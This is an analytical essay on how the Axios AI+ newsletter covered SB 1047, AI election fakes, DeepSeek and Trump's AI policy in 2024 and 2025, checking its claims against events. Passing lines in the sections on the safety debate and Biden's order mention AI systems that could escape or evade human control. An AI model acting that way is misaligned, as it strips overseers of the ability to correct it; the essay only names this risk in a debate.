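# Axios AI+, 2024 to 2025: how a daily newsletter covered SB 1047, the US election, DeepSeek and Trump's AI policy

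## What Axios AI+ is and how an issue is made

Axios AI+ is a free weekday email newsletter on artificial intelligence from Axios, a US news company that launched in 2017 and has belonged to Cox Enterprises since 2022. Its main author is Ina Fried, whom Axios lists as its chief technology correspondent. An issue takes four or five minutes to read and combines news, commentary and links to other outlets. In 2024 and 2025 the newsletter covered a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, fears about AI fakes in the US presidential campaign, the arrival of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the AI policy of the second Trump administration.

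Much of that coverage concerned things that had not yet happened or that readers could not check, including warnings of harm, accounts of unpublished government documents, and companies' descriptions of their own products. How far readers can trust an item therefore depends on where Axios got the information, and they cannot always tell that from the item.

### From Login to AI+

Axios AI+ began as Login, a general technology newsletter that Fried had written since 13 March 2017. In Login's last issue, on 14 July 2023, Axios announced that the newsletter would become AI+ the following Monday, saying that AI promised changes on the scale of the smartphone or the internet. AI+ would add an interview series (Human Intelligence), product reviews (Prompt) and features on AI's collisions with politics and society (Flash Point), and would continue to cover other technology news.

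Fried used the same issue to look back at Login's record on predictions. Its first issue had carried an interview with Bill Gates, who warned that the US was investing too little to be ready for the next pandemic. He also talked up virtual and augmented reality, which by 2023 had not lived up to the hype. Login had also covered 5G heavily, and Fried conceded that the new networks had yet to change much.

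Ryan Heath was AI+'s first co-author. He left with the issue of 10 May 2024, telling readers that he had "caught the AI bug" and was joining a startup. He had become the startup's head of communications, the trade site Talking Biz News reported in *Heath of Axios departs for legal tech company Robin AI*. Fried remained the regular author, and Madison Mills joined her as co-author in February 2026, according to Chris Roush's *Mills to cover AI for Axios* (2026).

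Scott Rosenberg, who had edited Login, stayed on as an editor. Megan Morrone joined as technology editor in September 2023, as Roush reported in *Axios hires Morrone as tech editor* (2023). Both are thanked in the credits of issues from May 2024 to August 2025. Technology policy reporters Ashley Gold and Maria Curi did much of the Washington reporting. There is no reliable public figure for AI+'s readership. Axios sometimes cites 2 million subscribers, but that figure is for its local newsletters.

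### One issue taken apart

The issue of 28 January 2025 follows the usual format. Fried opens with a line about a long day of flying home to San Francisco, then gives the issue's length as 1,084 words, a four-minute read. Five numbered items follow. The first, under the regular heading "1 big thing", is a short essay on what DeepSeek's cheap model meant for the industry's belief in ever larger systems. The second covers the fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares in 85 words. The third, on whether US companies could safely use DeepSeek, is the only one with interviews, both with executives at cybersecurity firms. The fourth, "Training data", is a list of links, which in this issue has only two, one to CNBC and one to Axios itself. In the fifth, "+ This", Fried names four films she watched on the plane. The issue ends with thanks to the editors and the copy editor.

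Short labels within each item show what each paragraph does. "State of play" introduces background, "Why it matters" the stakes, "What they're saying" quotations, "Yes, but" a complication and "The bottom line" a verdict. A hurried reader can pick out the argument from the labels alone, and someone returning a year later can quickly find the positions the newsletter took.

The newsletter uses these labels loosely, though. The lead item on 28 January has no "Yes, but". Its main qualification, that AI companies would keep buying Nvidia's chips and building data centers, is in the bullets under "The bottom line", where a skimmer may miss it. In the third item, "Yes, but" introduces the fact that Chinese hackers already get into US companies without DeepSeek's help, which is not much of a reason to worry less about China.

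The lead also omits evidence. It states that DeepSeek's model performs comparably to OpenAI's o1 without naming a test. It correctly attributes the claim of low cost to DeepSeek ("what it says is") but gives no figure, so readers have nothing to judge the claim by.

Axios calls this style Smart Brevity, and its founders have written a book about it. In the Axios article *Smart Brevity* (2025), they argue that distracted people won't engage with or remember long or confusing ideas, so writers should choose their most important point and state it in one sentence. The founders have a commercial interest in promoting the style. The article recommends their book, and The New Republic reported that a sister business, Axios HQ, charged companies $10,000 or more to learn the method.

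Colin Dickey, who reviewed the book for The New Republic in 2022, said he had read Axios for years and found the prose quick and pleasurable. But he complained that the book had "very little" on how to keep depth or nuance while cutting. He was judging a writing manual, not AI+, and the newsletter does better than the manual would suggest. The issue of 30 May 2025 led with an AI executive's forecast of mass job losses. It also cited economists who expected smaller losses, critics who said the industry had an interest in dramatic forecasts, and two companies whose plans to replace staff had not gone as far as announced. The format therefore has room for dissent, though the issue named none of the economists or critics and gave their reasoning only a sentence or two.

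### Terms the newsletter takes for granted

A four-minute issue also has little room to define terms such as "frontier model". A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time, and laws usually identify these models by the computing power or money used to train them. The term's meaning was already flexible in AI+'s first week. In the issue of 19 July 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's policy chief, argued that the company's new Llama 2 was not a frontier model, using a definition that covered highly capable models in risky fields.

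An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. Some orders only commission further work. Axios AI+ reported on 24 January 2025 that Trump's first AI order called for an "action plan" within 180 days but did not specify how to advance AI innovation.

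The AI safety debate is about how likely advanced AI is to cause serious harm, and whether governments should require safeguards or trust companies to adopt their own. The possible harms range from help with biological weapons to systems that escape human control. Clegg's interview was part of that debate. He played down Llama 2's abilities, while government experts worried that powerful models that anyone was free to modify could speed the development of engineered bioweapons. A week later, AI+ reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded a forum on the safety of frontier models. It added that, according to critics, the promises the companies had just made to the White House had no concrete targets.

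### Where the material came from

Some of it was the newsletter's own reporting, and some of these items were much easier to check than others. The lead story on 15 January 2025 described the federal cybersecurity agency's playbook for sharing news of attacks on AI systems. The agency had published the playbook the day before, so anyone could compare the two. The 6 August 2025 issue carried a "scoop" that Anthropic would offer its products to the federal government for as little as $1. It relied on a single unnamed source close to Anthropic, who added that the government did not yet know. Such an item is a sourced preview, a report on an unpublished document or decision that relies on people who have seen it or been briefed on it. Such sources often have a reason to want the story out. The same applies to the 4 February 2025 report that the head of the data company Scale AI was on his way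 to Washington to see officials, which AI+ attributed only to "sources".

AI+ also regularly carried work from other Axios desks, including Sara Fischer's reporting on the media business, Dan Primack's on deals and a column by the founders Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen. These pieces appeared either as full items or as one line in the list of links.

Until August 2025, only paying subscribers could read the policy coverage of Axios Pro, the company's subscription service. Gold and Curi wrote for it, and AI+ reprinted some of its reports and linked to others. On 30 May 2025, for example, readers of the free newsletter got one sentence on a Pro scoop about a new name for the government's AI Safety Institute. They couldn't tell from it how many people had confirmed the story or how firm the plan was.

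That arrangement ended on 4 August 2025, when Axios told Pro's policy subscribers that it was "bringing our policy coverage out from behind the Pro paywall" and that the reporters would now write for its free newsletters. Axios presented the change as a service to readers. Oliver Darcy, who obtained the note and published it in *Axios' Quiet Retreat* (2025), saw the change as a sign that Axios had failed to make money from inside information in Washington. Both explanations can be true. AI+ gained a sister newsletter as a result, the Friday *Axios AI+ Government*, which Gold and Curi launched on 12 September 2025. The first issue led with an exclusive interview with the White House science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios.

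The last source was Axios's own AI+ Summits, where its journalists interview executives and politicians before an audience. At the first, in San Francisco in November 2023, Gold and Curi led a discussion on AI innovation and regulation. Axios held two summits in 2024, in New York on 5 June and San Francisco on 17 December. It held three in 2025, in New York on 4 June, Washington on 17 September and San Francisco on 4 December.

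Axios's events supplied a good deal of the newsletter's material. The issue of 18 December 2024 carried three reports from the previous day's summit and promised more for the next day. The lead story of a September 2025 issue was based on interviews held on stage in Washington. The events gave AI+ direct access to people who run AI companies, and they also meant that some of its lead stories were about what guests had said at an Axios event.

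Sponsors help pay for these events, and some of them are companies that AI+ covers. The sponsors of the June 2025 summit in New York were mostly consulting, travel and software firms. Axios's write-up of the December 2025 summit lists Meta, which develops AI models, among five sponsors, and Anthropic was a sponsor of the March 2026 summit in Washington. Axios names the sponsors in these write-ups, and the December 2025 one puts remarks by two sponsors' executives under a separate heading. Nothing in the coverage shows that sponsorship led to more favorable stories.

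### The agreement with OpenAI

Axios and OpenAI announced a larger financial tie, a three-year agreement, on 15 January 2025. According to Axios's news report that day, OpenAI would pay for Axios to open local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, and Axios could build its own tools on OpenAI's technology. In return, ChatGPT would use Axios journalism to answer questions, with attributed summaries, quotations and links.

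VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, wrote in *Axios, OpenAI go big in local* (2025) that the agreement followed months of discussion about how AI could help bring local news to more places. He added that all Axios staff now had OpenAI's business tools and that the company saw AI as vital to its plans, though "not to report stories". OpenAI's announcement (2025) called the deal the next phase of its work with publishers. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had directly funded newsrooms, and recalled VandeHei's earlier scorn for media companies "begging OpenAI and Google for money".

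The fullest independent account is Issie Lapowsky's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (CJR, 2026). Lapowsky found that the agreement lets OpenAI train its models on Axios's free published coverage, and that OpenAI's support had grown from four local newsletters to thirteen. Neither company would reveal the sum, so outsiders cannot tell how much Axios depends on it. VandeHei told Lapowsky that the contract is "silent" on the separation between business and editorial decisions because both sides took Axios's independence as a given.

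AI+ reported the agreement as its second item on the day it was announced, and mentioned it irregularly after that. On 30 May 2025, below an item on a licensing deal between the New York Times and Amazon, AI+ disclosed that OpenAI could access part of Axios's story archives, was helping to fund four local newsrooms and provided some AI tools. The disclosure ended, "Axios has editorial independence." AI+ repeated the text on 2 June 2025, under a lead item about AI and the web that mentioned OpenAI's deals with publishers, including Axios. Neither disclosure mentioned model training.

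The web versions of seven other 2025 issues that report on OpenAI have no such note: those of 22, 24, 28 and 30 January, 4 February, 18 July and 6 August. In three of them, OpenAI is the subject of the lead item or close to it. The sample is small, but it fits CJR's finding that Axios leaves the agreement out of most OpenAI stories unless they concern media deals. That distinction is not always clear. The 30 January issue mentioned that the New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI, but it carried no disclosure.

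It is harder to say whether the money affected the coverage. Nine days after the announcement, AI+ was critical of OpenAI's new web-browsing agent, writing that it offered only "slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order grocery deliveries". The lead story on 6 August was much warmer about OpenAI's new open models, and quoted an executive at Amazon, which was already offering them to its customers. These two items prove nothing either way. VandeHei told CJR that readers should decide for themselves whether Axios favors OpenAI or any other sponsor. They would need to know about the agreement to do that, but most AI+ issues that covered OpenAI did not mention it.

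## Warnings of future harm in 2024: SB 1047 and AI fakes in the election campaign

Two of AI+'s running stories in 2024 were mainly about harm that had not yet happened. One was SB 1047, a California bill meant to keep the largest AI models from helping to cause mass deaths or very costly cyberattacks. The other was the fear that AI fakes would mislead voters in the presidential election. With little damage to cover, the newsletter mostly reported what politicians, founders and campaigners expected. For SB 1047, it could also have checked their claims against the bill's text.

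### The lead item of 26 June 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. When Axios AI+ led with the bill on 26 June, the state Senate had passed it 32 to 1, and committees of the Assembly, the other chamber, were considering it.

The item briefly summarized the bill, which would require makers of frontier models to test them, certify that they were safe, and have a "kill switch" to shut them down at any time. The state attorney general could take legal action if a model caused "critical harms", and a new Frontier Model Division within the state government would set and enforce the safety standards. The bill would apply only to models above a "very high threshold" of computing power and money.

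The item did not say what the threshold was. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. Lack of space is a weak excuse for the omission, since Legal Dive also writes in short bullets and gave the $100 million figure near the top of its report on the bill's veto.

The $100 million figure matters because the rest of the item is largely about whom the bill would affect. It quoted a letter in which about 140 founders of AI startups said the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". Wiener replied that there was a lot of misinformation about the bill, including the claim that it would apply to startups. Had the item included the figure, readers could have seen that he was right about nearly all of them. The founders could still suffer indirectly, for instance if the makers of large models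 left the state or stopped releasing models for others to build on. The item mentioned critics who feared for open source AI, but it didn't separate this indirect harm from the claim that the bill would apply to startups.

Y Combinator, which invests in young companies, wrote the letter. In April, Axios AI+ had reported that more than half of the 260 companies in Y Combinator's latest group were building or using AI, and that they could do so without raising hundreds of millions of dollars. In its June item, Axios AI+ named Y Combinator as the letter's author but did not mention the firm's stake in the outcome.

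Some of Wiener's own statements also needed checking. He listed the idea of software "developers going to jail" as misinformation, but the bill at that point required companies to certify their safety testing under penalty of perjury, according to an August 2024 article in Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). The critics exaggerated a real provision, since the penalty was for lying to the state, not for building a dangerous model.

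The item's summary also made the bill sound milder than it was by suggesting that the attorney general could act only after a model had caused harm. In June the bill still let the state sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, a power that Wiener dropped from the bill in August.

"We're setting the threshold for models that frankly don't exist and won't soon," Wiener told a conference the day before the issue came out. His forecast held for about a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that by October 2025, outside analysts estimated that a few models had passed 10^26 operations, counting later rounds of training.

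### What divided the two sides

Under the label "Between the lines", the June item said that supporters and critics disagreed on at least one of three questions: whether AI can become dangerous to humanity, whether the law should regulate a technology or only its uses, and whether regulation inherently stifles innovation.

The distinction between regulating a technology and regulating its uses was the most useful of these to point out, because Governor Gavin Newsom relied on it when he vetoed the bill three months later. The item didn't explain it, but CJR's article gives the arguments. Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project, compared AI to a kitchen knife, which can cut an onion or stab a person, and said governments should stop people from misusing the knife rather than regulate the knife itself. Kelsey Piper of Vox pointed out that US law already treats products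 differently. Carmakers are liable when a faulty car hurts someone, but the makers of search engines are not liable for what people do with the results. The dispute is therefore partly about whether an AI model is more like a car or a search engine.

AI+ noted that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, but it didn't give their reasons or quote anyone who disagreed with them about the danger to humanity. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the bill rested on a "completely hypothetical science fiction scenario". Wiener later told KQED that people were already trying to do the things the bill covered, such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon, and that AI could make them easier. This is a better argument than an appeal to famous supporters because it doesn't require believing that an AI system will act on its own.

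The question about innovation was badly worded, because a person can think regulation is often harmless and still think this bill would have driven companies out of California.

CJR's article summarized the debate using other outlets' work, including that of the New York Times, TechCrunch and Platformer, and did not judge how well the press had covered it. It is much longer than the AI+ item and adds details the item left out. "Critical harm" included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill barred companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, but did not define the phrase. Wiener had drafted it with input from the Center for AI Safety, a group that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, so the bill's supporters also included interested parties. AI+ presented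 only critics who thought the bill went too far, while CJR also included one who thought it too weak, the law professor Gabriel Weil, who wanted developers to pay even for harm they could not have foreseen.

CJR wrongly reported in August that the bill was going to the full state Senate, which had already passed it in May. AI+ had correctly reported in June that the bill was in the Assembly.

### The August amendments

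Wiener substantially amended the bill on 15 August 2024 in response to industry advice, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Axios explained the changes most clearly in *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world*, published on its website on 28 August. The new version had no criminal penalties, let the attorney general seek civil penalties only after harm had occurred, and dropped the Frontier Model Division.

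The legal standard also changed, from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care". Reasonable care, the usual test in US negligence law, means taking the precautions that a sensible company would take. "Reasonable assurance" is closer to a promise about the result. Axios correctly called the new standard lower, but did not explain the difference.

Axios's account of the oversight body was incomplete. The amended bill created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, appointed by the governor and the legislature, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported. Axios described the abandoned division as "a new regulatory body just for AI", which could leave readers thinking that no such body remained.

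Axios corrected its article on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change what it does. Under the amended bill, an open source developer who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning did not count as a "developer". The corrected text says that liability would then rest with the model's original developer. This rule was central to the open source dispute because it protected small companies and academics who adapt a free model, but left the company that released the model responsible for what they made of it. Meta, which releases free models, opposed the bill.

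The same article set out where the main players stood:

- Anthropic offered cautious support after the changes, some of which it had asked for.
- OpenAI opposed the bill, saying that it could "stifle innovation" and that regulating AI was a job for the federal government.
- Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said California "should probably pass" it, and called this "a tough call".
- Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and several other members of Congress from California urged the state to reject it.

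Axios was skeptical of Musk, noting that he had called for a six-month pause in AI development while his own AI work went ahead. It did not look at the commercial interests of Anthropic or OpenAI in the same way, though it quoted a supporter of the bill who said AI companies simply did not want to be accountable. It also published parts of a letter against the bill that the tech industry coalition Chamber of Progress and its allies had shared with Axios first.

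AI+ returned to the bill on 30 August in a short third item, after both chambers had passed it. It gave the final Senate vote as 29 to 9, while the European Audiovisual Observatory gives 30 to 9. AI+ reported that many tech groups opposed the bill's provisions and that others thought them workable, but it did not say what the provisions were or that they had changed. A reader relying on the 26 June and 30 August issues would have thought that the bill on Newsom's desk still created a Frontier Model Division, which Wiener had removed two weeks earlier.

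### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full on thezvi, Newsom accepted a good part of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that it might have to act without Congress. But he objected to singling out models by their cost and computing power. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He added that any rules should be based on evidence about how AI systems' abilities were developing.

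Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, gave the strongest reply. Users can quickly put a general-purpose model to uses its developer never intended. If the developer also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run and alter it, and nobody can recall it. Rules on use then come too late, and only the developer can take precautions in time. This argument is persuasive for weapons and cyberattacks, but less so for everyday harms such as an unfair loan decision, where the setting matters a great deal.

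The point about smaller models is harder to defend. One of the commentators Mowshowitz quoted pointed out that if smaller models are dangerous too, that is a reason to add rules for them later, not to have none for the largest. The point is also hard to square with what Newsom told a business audience earlier that month, that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. The bill had also set off an intense lobbying campaign, Brice (2024) reported in Fortune's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Mowshowitz concluded that the stated reason was not the real one. Lobbying and an awkward argument don't prove that, but Newsom's later decisions make it more plausible.

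Fried contributed to *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, the report on Axios's website. It quoted Newsom's objection about high-risk settings and basic functions, but left out the one about smaller models, which his critics found hardest to believe. Google and OpenAI thanked Newsom or praised his commitment to innovation, Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity", and the nonprofit Accountable Tech called it "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". Nobody in the report answered Newsom's argument about regulating uses, so it gave readers little help in judging whether he was right.

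Newsom did sign narrower AI bills that season. One makes companies disclose information about their training data, and another requires watermarks on AI-generated content, as Friedland (2024) noted in a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

### SB 53, a year later

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Axios took the law as evidence that states were keen to regulate AI at a time when the Trump administration wanted them to hold off.

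SB 53 can also be used to test Newsom's reasons for the veto. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in SB 1047. According to the Carnegie Endowment, most of its requirements apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but the law he signed is at least as narrow in this respect. In 2024 he had wanted guardrails for the deployment of AI, but the announcement of the new law, the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), praised "commonsense guardrails on the development of frontier artificial intelligence models".

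A more charitable reading is that SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do, and a governor might accept a crude threshold for light duties that he would reject for heavier ones. On that reading, though, the main problem with SB 1047 was the weight of its duties rather than the size of the models.

In August 2024, AI+ wrote that SB 1047 could dictate how other states moved forward. The veto ended that possibility for the bill, but the broader expectation that California would influence AI rules beyond the state has held up. In April 2026, Axios judged in *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) that AI companies would probably treat California's rules as a de facto national standard.

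### AI fakes in the election campaign

Axios AI+ opened its election coverage on 3 January 2024 with the headline "Welcome to the generative AI election era". Ryan Heath wrote that conditions were "ripe for bad actors" to use AI to suppress votes, libel candidates and incite violence. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Russia's interference in 2016 was "child's play" by comparison. Katie Harbath, Meta's former head of election safety, was calmer and advised people to "panic responsibly". The item gave some evidence of attempts, including Microsoft's statement that it had caught Beijing using AI-generated material to sway US voters, but no evidence that such material had changed anyone's vote.

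Within three weeks, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. "It's already happening," Axios wrote in another newsletter, Axios PM, on 22 January (Axios, 2024). Investigators found that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, had hired someone to make the recording, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 628*. Kramer is American, while the official warnings that AI+ had reported in January were about China, Russia and Iran.

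On 8 April, AI+ led with a campaign to "inoculate" voters against AI fakes. Its main source was Miles Taylor of The Future US, the nonprofit coordinating the campaign, who called the lack of preparation "a disaster waiting to happen". The group had made two sample advertisements, one of which showed an AI caller frightening a woman in Arizona away from the polls. Under "Reality check", Heath doubted that $5 million of advertising would be enough, but he did not ask whether the threat was as large as Taylor said. The item also mentioned that Google, Meta and OpenAI had joined a pledge by 20 companies to combat deceptive AI election content, but not what the companies had promised or how anyone would know if they had done it.

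By September, at least 26 states had responded to the warnings by passing or considering rules on AI in election communications, and 19 of them had laws in place, according to an Axios analysis included in *Your own private AI-daho* (Fried, 2024) on 23 September. But the item's two examples of deception were the New Hampshire call from January and a July 2023 advertisement in which a group backing Ron DeSantis imitated Donald Trump's voice. Six weeks before the election, AI+ gave no newer example to support its statement that experts were "increasingly" sounding the alarm.

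AI+ had already questioned those alarms in the summer. Its 23 July headline was "The AI disinformation dystopia that wasn't", though the text said more cautiously that deepfakes "have yet to become" the catastrophe experts had warned about. AI+ cited a doctored photo from the attempt to assassinate Trump, in which Secret Service agents appeared to smile. News organizations quickly debunked it with ordinary methods such as reverse image search. AI+ added that most viral falsehoods still relied on real material with a false caption or other misleading context.

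This was a useful correction to the January and April items, but it came more than three months before the vote and rested on a handful of cases. Quick fact checks show that journalists spotted a fake, but not how many people saw it first or kept believing it, and the item acknowledged that the photo was still on X with a note attached. None of these issues measured how far AI fakes affected voters.

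Three weeks later, on 13 August, Axios AI+ described the "liar's dividend", which means that once people know convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Its example was Trump's false claim that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent a crowd at a Detroit airport, where many people had seen the crowd and taken their own photos. Some defendants in the January 6 Capitol riot cases had already tried this with photos of themselves. This warning had better evidence than the earlier ones because the false claim was public and witnesses could contradict it, but the evidence did not show how many people Trump had convinced. AI+ also conceded that warnings about deepfakes had made such denials easier, but did not mention that it had published several of those warnings itself.

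## Predictions and inside accounts of Trump's AI policy, checked against events

After Donald Trump won the election on 5 November 2024, AI+ published predictions about his AI policy. These are easier to check than fears about deepfakes because presidents publish their executive orders.

### The morning after the election

Under the headline "Trump win gives young AI a ticket to run wild", Axios AI+ wrote on 6 November that voters had chosen a "permissive, anything-goes household" for AI to grow up in. It pointed to Republicans' long dislike of regulation and the MAGA movement's anger at content moderation, and noted that Elon Musk was close to Trump. It conceded that Trump "hasn't said much about AI".

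But Trump had said enough to support the forecast. He had promised during the campaign to rescind Biden's AI order, as Frazier (2025) noted in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, and the Republican platform had called Biden's approach "dangerous", according to FedScoop's *Trump AI plan and orders aim to deregulate, police bias and compete globally* (2025). The newsletter issue mentioned neither the promise nor the platform.

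Nobody can test "run wild" because the essay didn't say what would count as running wild. The issue's second item predicted more specifically that talk of AI safety would give way to deregulation and competition with China. It said any repeal of Biden's order would be "largely moot" because agencies were already well into the work, though Trump could still drop the reporting duties on AI developers. It also warned that policy would "quickly shift depending on the president's whims", a hedge that would have fit almost any outcome.

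The forecast about safety soon came true. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In its review of Trump's first 100 days, Axios Pro described the focus on AI safety as "all but dead in D.C."

### What Biden's order required

Biden's AI order mostly assigned tasks to federal agencies. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave (Federal Register, 2023). The Department of Energy had the same time to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

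A short part of the order applied to companies. It used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", powerful models that could, for example, help amateurs make biological weapons, find targets for cyberattacks or evade human control. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected model weights from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure SB 1047 also used, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. These rules gave the government no power to block a model's release.

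### Repeal or rebrand

On 5 December 2024, Axios AI+ led with the idea that Trump's promised repeal of Biden's AI executive order "could end up being more of a rebrand". Agencies had already met more than 100 of the order's deadlines, and AI+ said this work could be hard to reverse. It added that the order mostly did not aim to regulate the private sector. Trump had also signed AI orders of his own in his first term, on technical standards, the workforce and the government's use of AI. The only outsider AI+ quoted was Craig Albright of BSA, which lobbies for software companies. He said the new administration could build on that earlier approach, but given BSA's role, he was asking for this as much as predicting it.

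AI+ also listed what it thought was in danger, including the reporting duty, a rule that agencies consider climate impact when buying AI, and tasks due after the inauguration, such as setting up at least four research institutes by April.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, ending the reporting duty that both issues had identified as vulnerable. His replacement order of 23 January (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy of "global AI dominance", or propose doing so.

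The 100 deadlines therefore offered less protection than AI+ supposed. An agency can meet a deadline by publishing guidance and later withdraw it. AI+ had counted how much work agencies had finished, which is weak evidence of how hard that work would be to undo.

Axios Pro made the opposite error in its report on the replacement order. It wrote that officials were to "review and freeze any policies" from Biden's order, but the new order called for action only against those that conflicted with Trump's policy. It also said Biden's order had "focused on regulating the technology", seven weeks after AI+ had told readers that the order mostly didn't regulate AI.

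A good deal of Biden's AI policy survived. Trump's January order told the White House budget office to revise two memos on agencies' use of AI, not to scrap them. Trump also initially left Biden's January 2025 order on data centers and energy in place, as Frazier noted. AI+ had wondered whether Musk's cost-cutters would target the agencies' chief AI officers, but in July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended making the officers' council the main forum for coordinating the government's adoption of AI. The plan also kept a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power, FedScoop reported.

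"Rebrand" thus fairly describes what happened to the government's own use of AI and its support for research, but not what happened to the oversight of developers, because Trump ended the reporting duty and put no comparable review of new models in its place for more than a year.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models for 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that some of the order's tasks resembled those in Biden's order. This was a rebrand of sorts, but it came 18 months after AI+ suggested one and in a weaker form.

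### Volatility and Stargate

Two days after the inauguration, Axios AI+ summed up the tech industry's situation under Trump in one word, "volatile," citing his record of sudden reversals. Events soon bore this out. Axios Pro's review of the first 100 days described rising tariffs and two orders delaying a ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. But almost any policy change would have confirmed the forecast. It was also less true of AI than of trade, since the administration's main position on AI hardly changed in 2025. It favored few obligations for developers and talked often of beating China.

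In a less prominent but more accurate sentence in the same issue, AI+ wrote that Trump had shown no sign of seeing an important role for government in regulating AI "beyond assuring that conservative voices aren't limited". Six months later, he signed an order against "woke" AI.

The issue also covered Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX to build data centers for OpenAI. Trump had announced it at the White House the day before. The partners committed $100 billion to start and spoke of up to $500 billion over four years. AI+ sensibly put the smaller figure in its headline. It judged that the money "would likely have flowed regardless of who occupied the White House", because the rush to build data centers was already two years old. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, had also promised a $50 billion investment before Trump's first term.

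Nobody can prove what would have happened if the election had gone the other way, but the evidence supports AI+'s judgment. Axios Pro reported that when Musk said Stargate did not have the money, Trump replied that "the government's not putting up anything". Biden had also signed an order to help data center construction shortly before he left office, so the partners could have expected some federal help from either party. The judgment leaves out speed, though. A president can affect how quickly companies get permits and power, and Trump signed an order on this in July.

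### A new name for the AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, to check that leading models did not pose excessive risks. On 30 May 2025, Axios AI+ included one sentence on an Axios Pro scoop about a plan to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership.

The administration adopted the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to LawAI, a legal research group. Axios Pro had correctly reported that a new name was coming, but its version included "safety", the word that mattered most, which the final name left out. The scoop said "planning", and officials may have changed their minds after the name leaked. Still, someone who read only the scoop would have thought the administration was willing to keep "safety" in the name.

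The institute's name is also only a limited guide to its work. Axios Pro reported that budget and staff cuts had already "gutted" it by late April. The administration still kept giving it assignments, including testing Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

### The AI Action Plan, before and after

The action plan that Trump had ordered in January 2025 was due in late July. On 18 July, Axios AI+ led with a preview, "Inside Trump's AI action plan", based on information from two people briefed on the plan. Five days later, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), and Trump signed three related orders.

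| | Preview, 18 July | Published, 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 pages | 23 or 28 pages, depending on the count |
| Content | Largely aspirations, with some requests for information and guidance documents | More than 90 recommended actions |
| Timetable | Goals for Trump's second term | Six months to a year for every action, according to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios |
| Copyright | Unlikely to go far into the debate | Not directly addressed |
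| Executive orders | AI infrastructure, exports and "woke" AI | Faster permits for data centers and power plants, exports, and "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" |

The preview was most accurate on the three executive orders, naming the subject of each while warning that the details "aren't set in stone". Its single source on copyright was right that the plan would leave the subject out. But Trump raised it in his speech on 23 July and sympathized with companies that want to train AI on copyrighted work without asking or paying.

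"Aspirations" is harder to score. A White House spokesperson, Victoria LaCivita, had told AI+ that the plan would be "strong, specific, and actionable", and parts of it are. NIST, for instance, is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk. Other actions require little, such as having a Commerce Department agency "convene stakeholders" on open models. In the plan's opening chapters, most actions have a lead agency, but none has a deadline. AI+ underestimated how detailed the plan would be, but the plan's recommendations are still closer to statements of intent than to rules.

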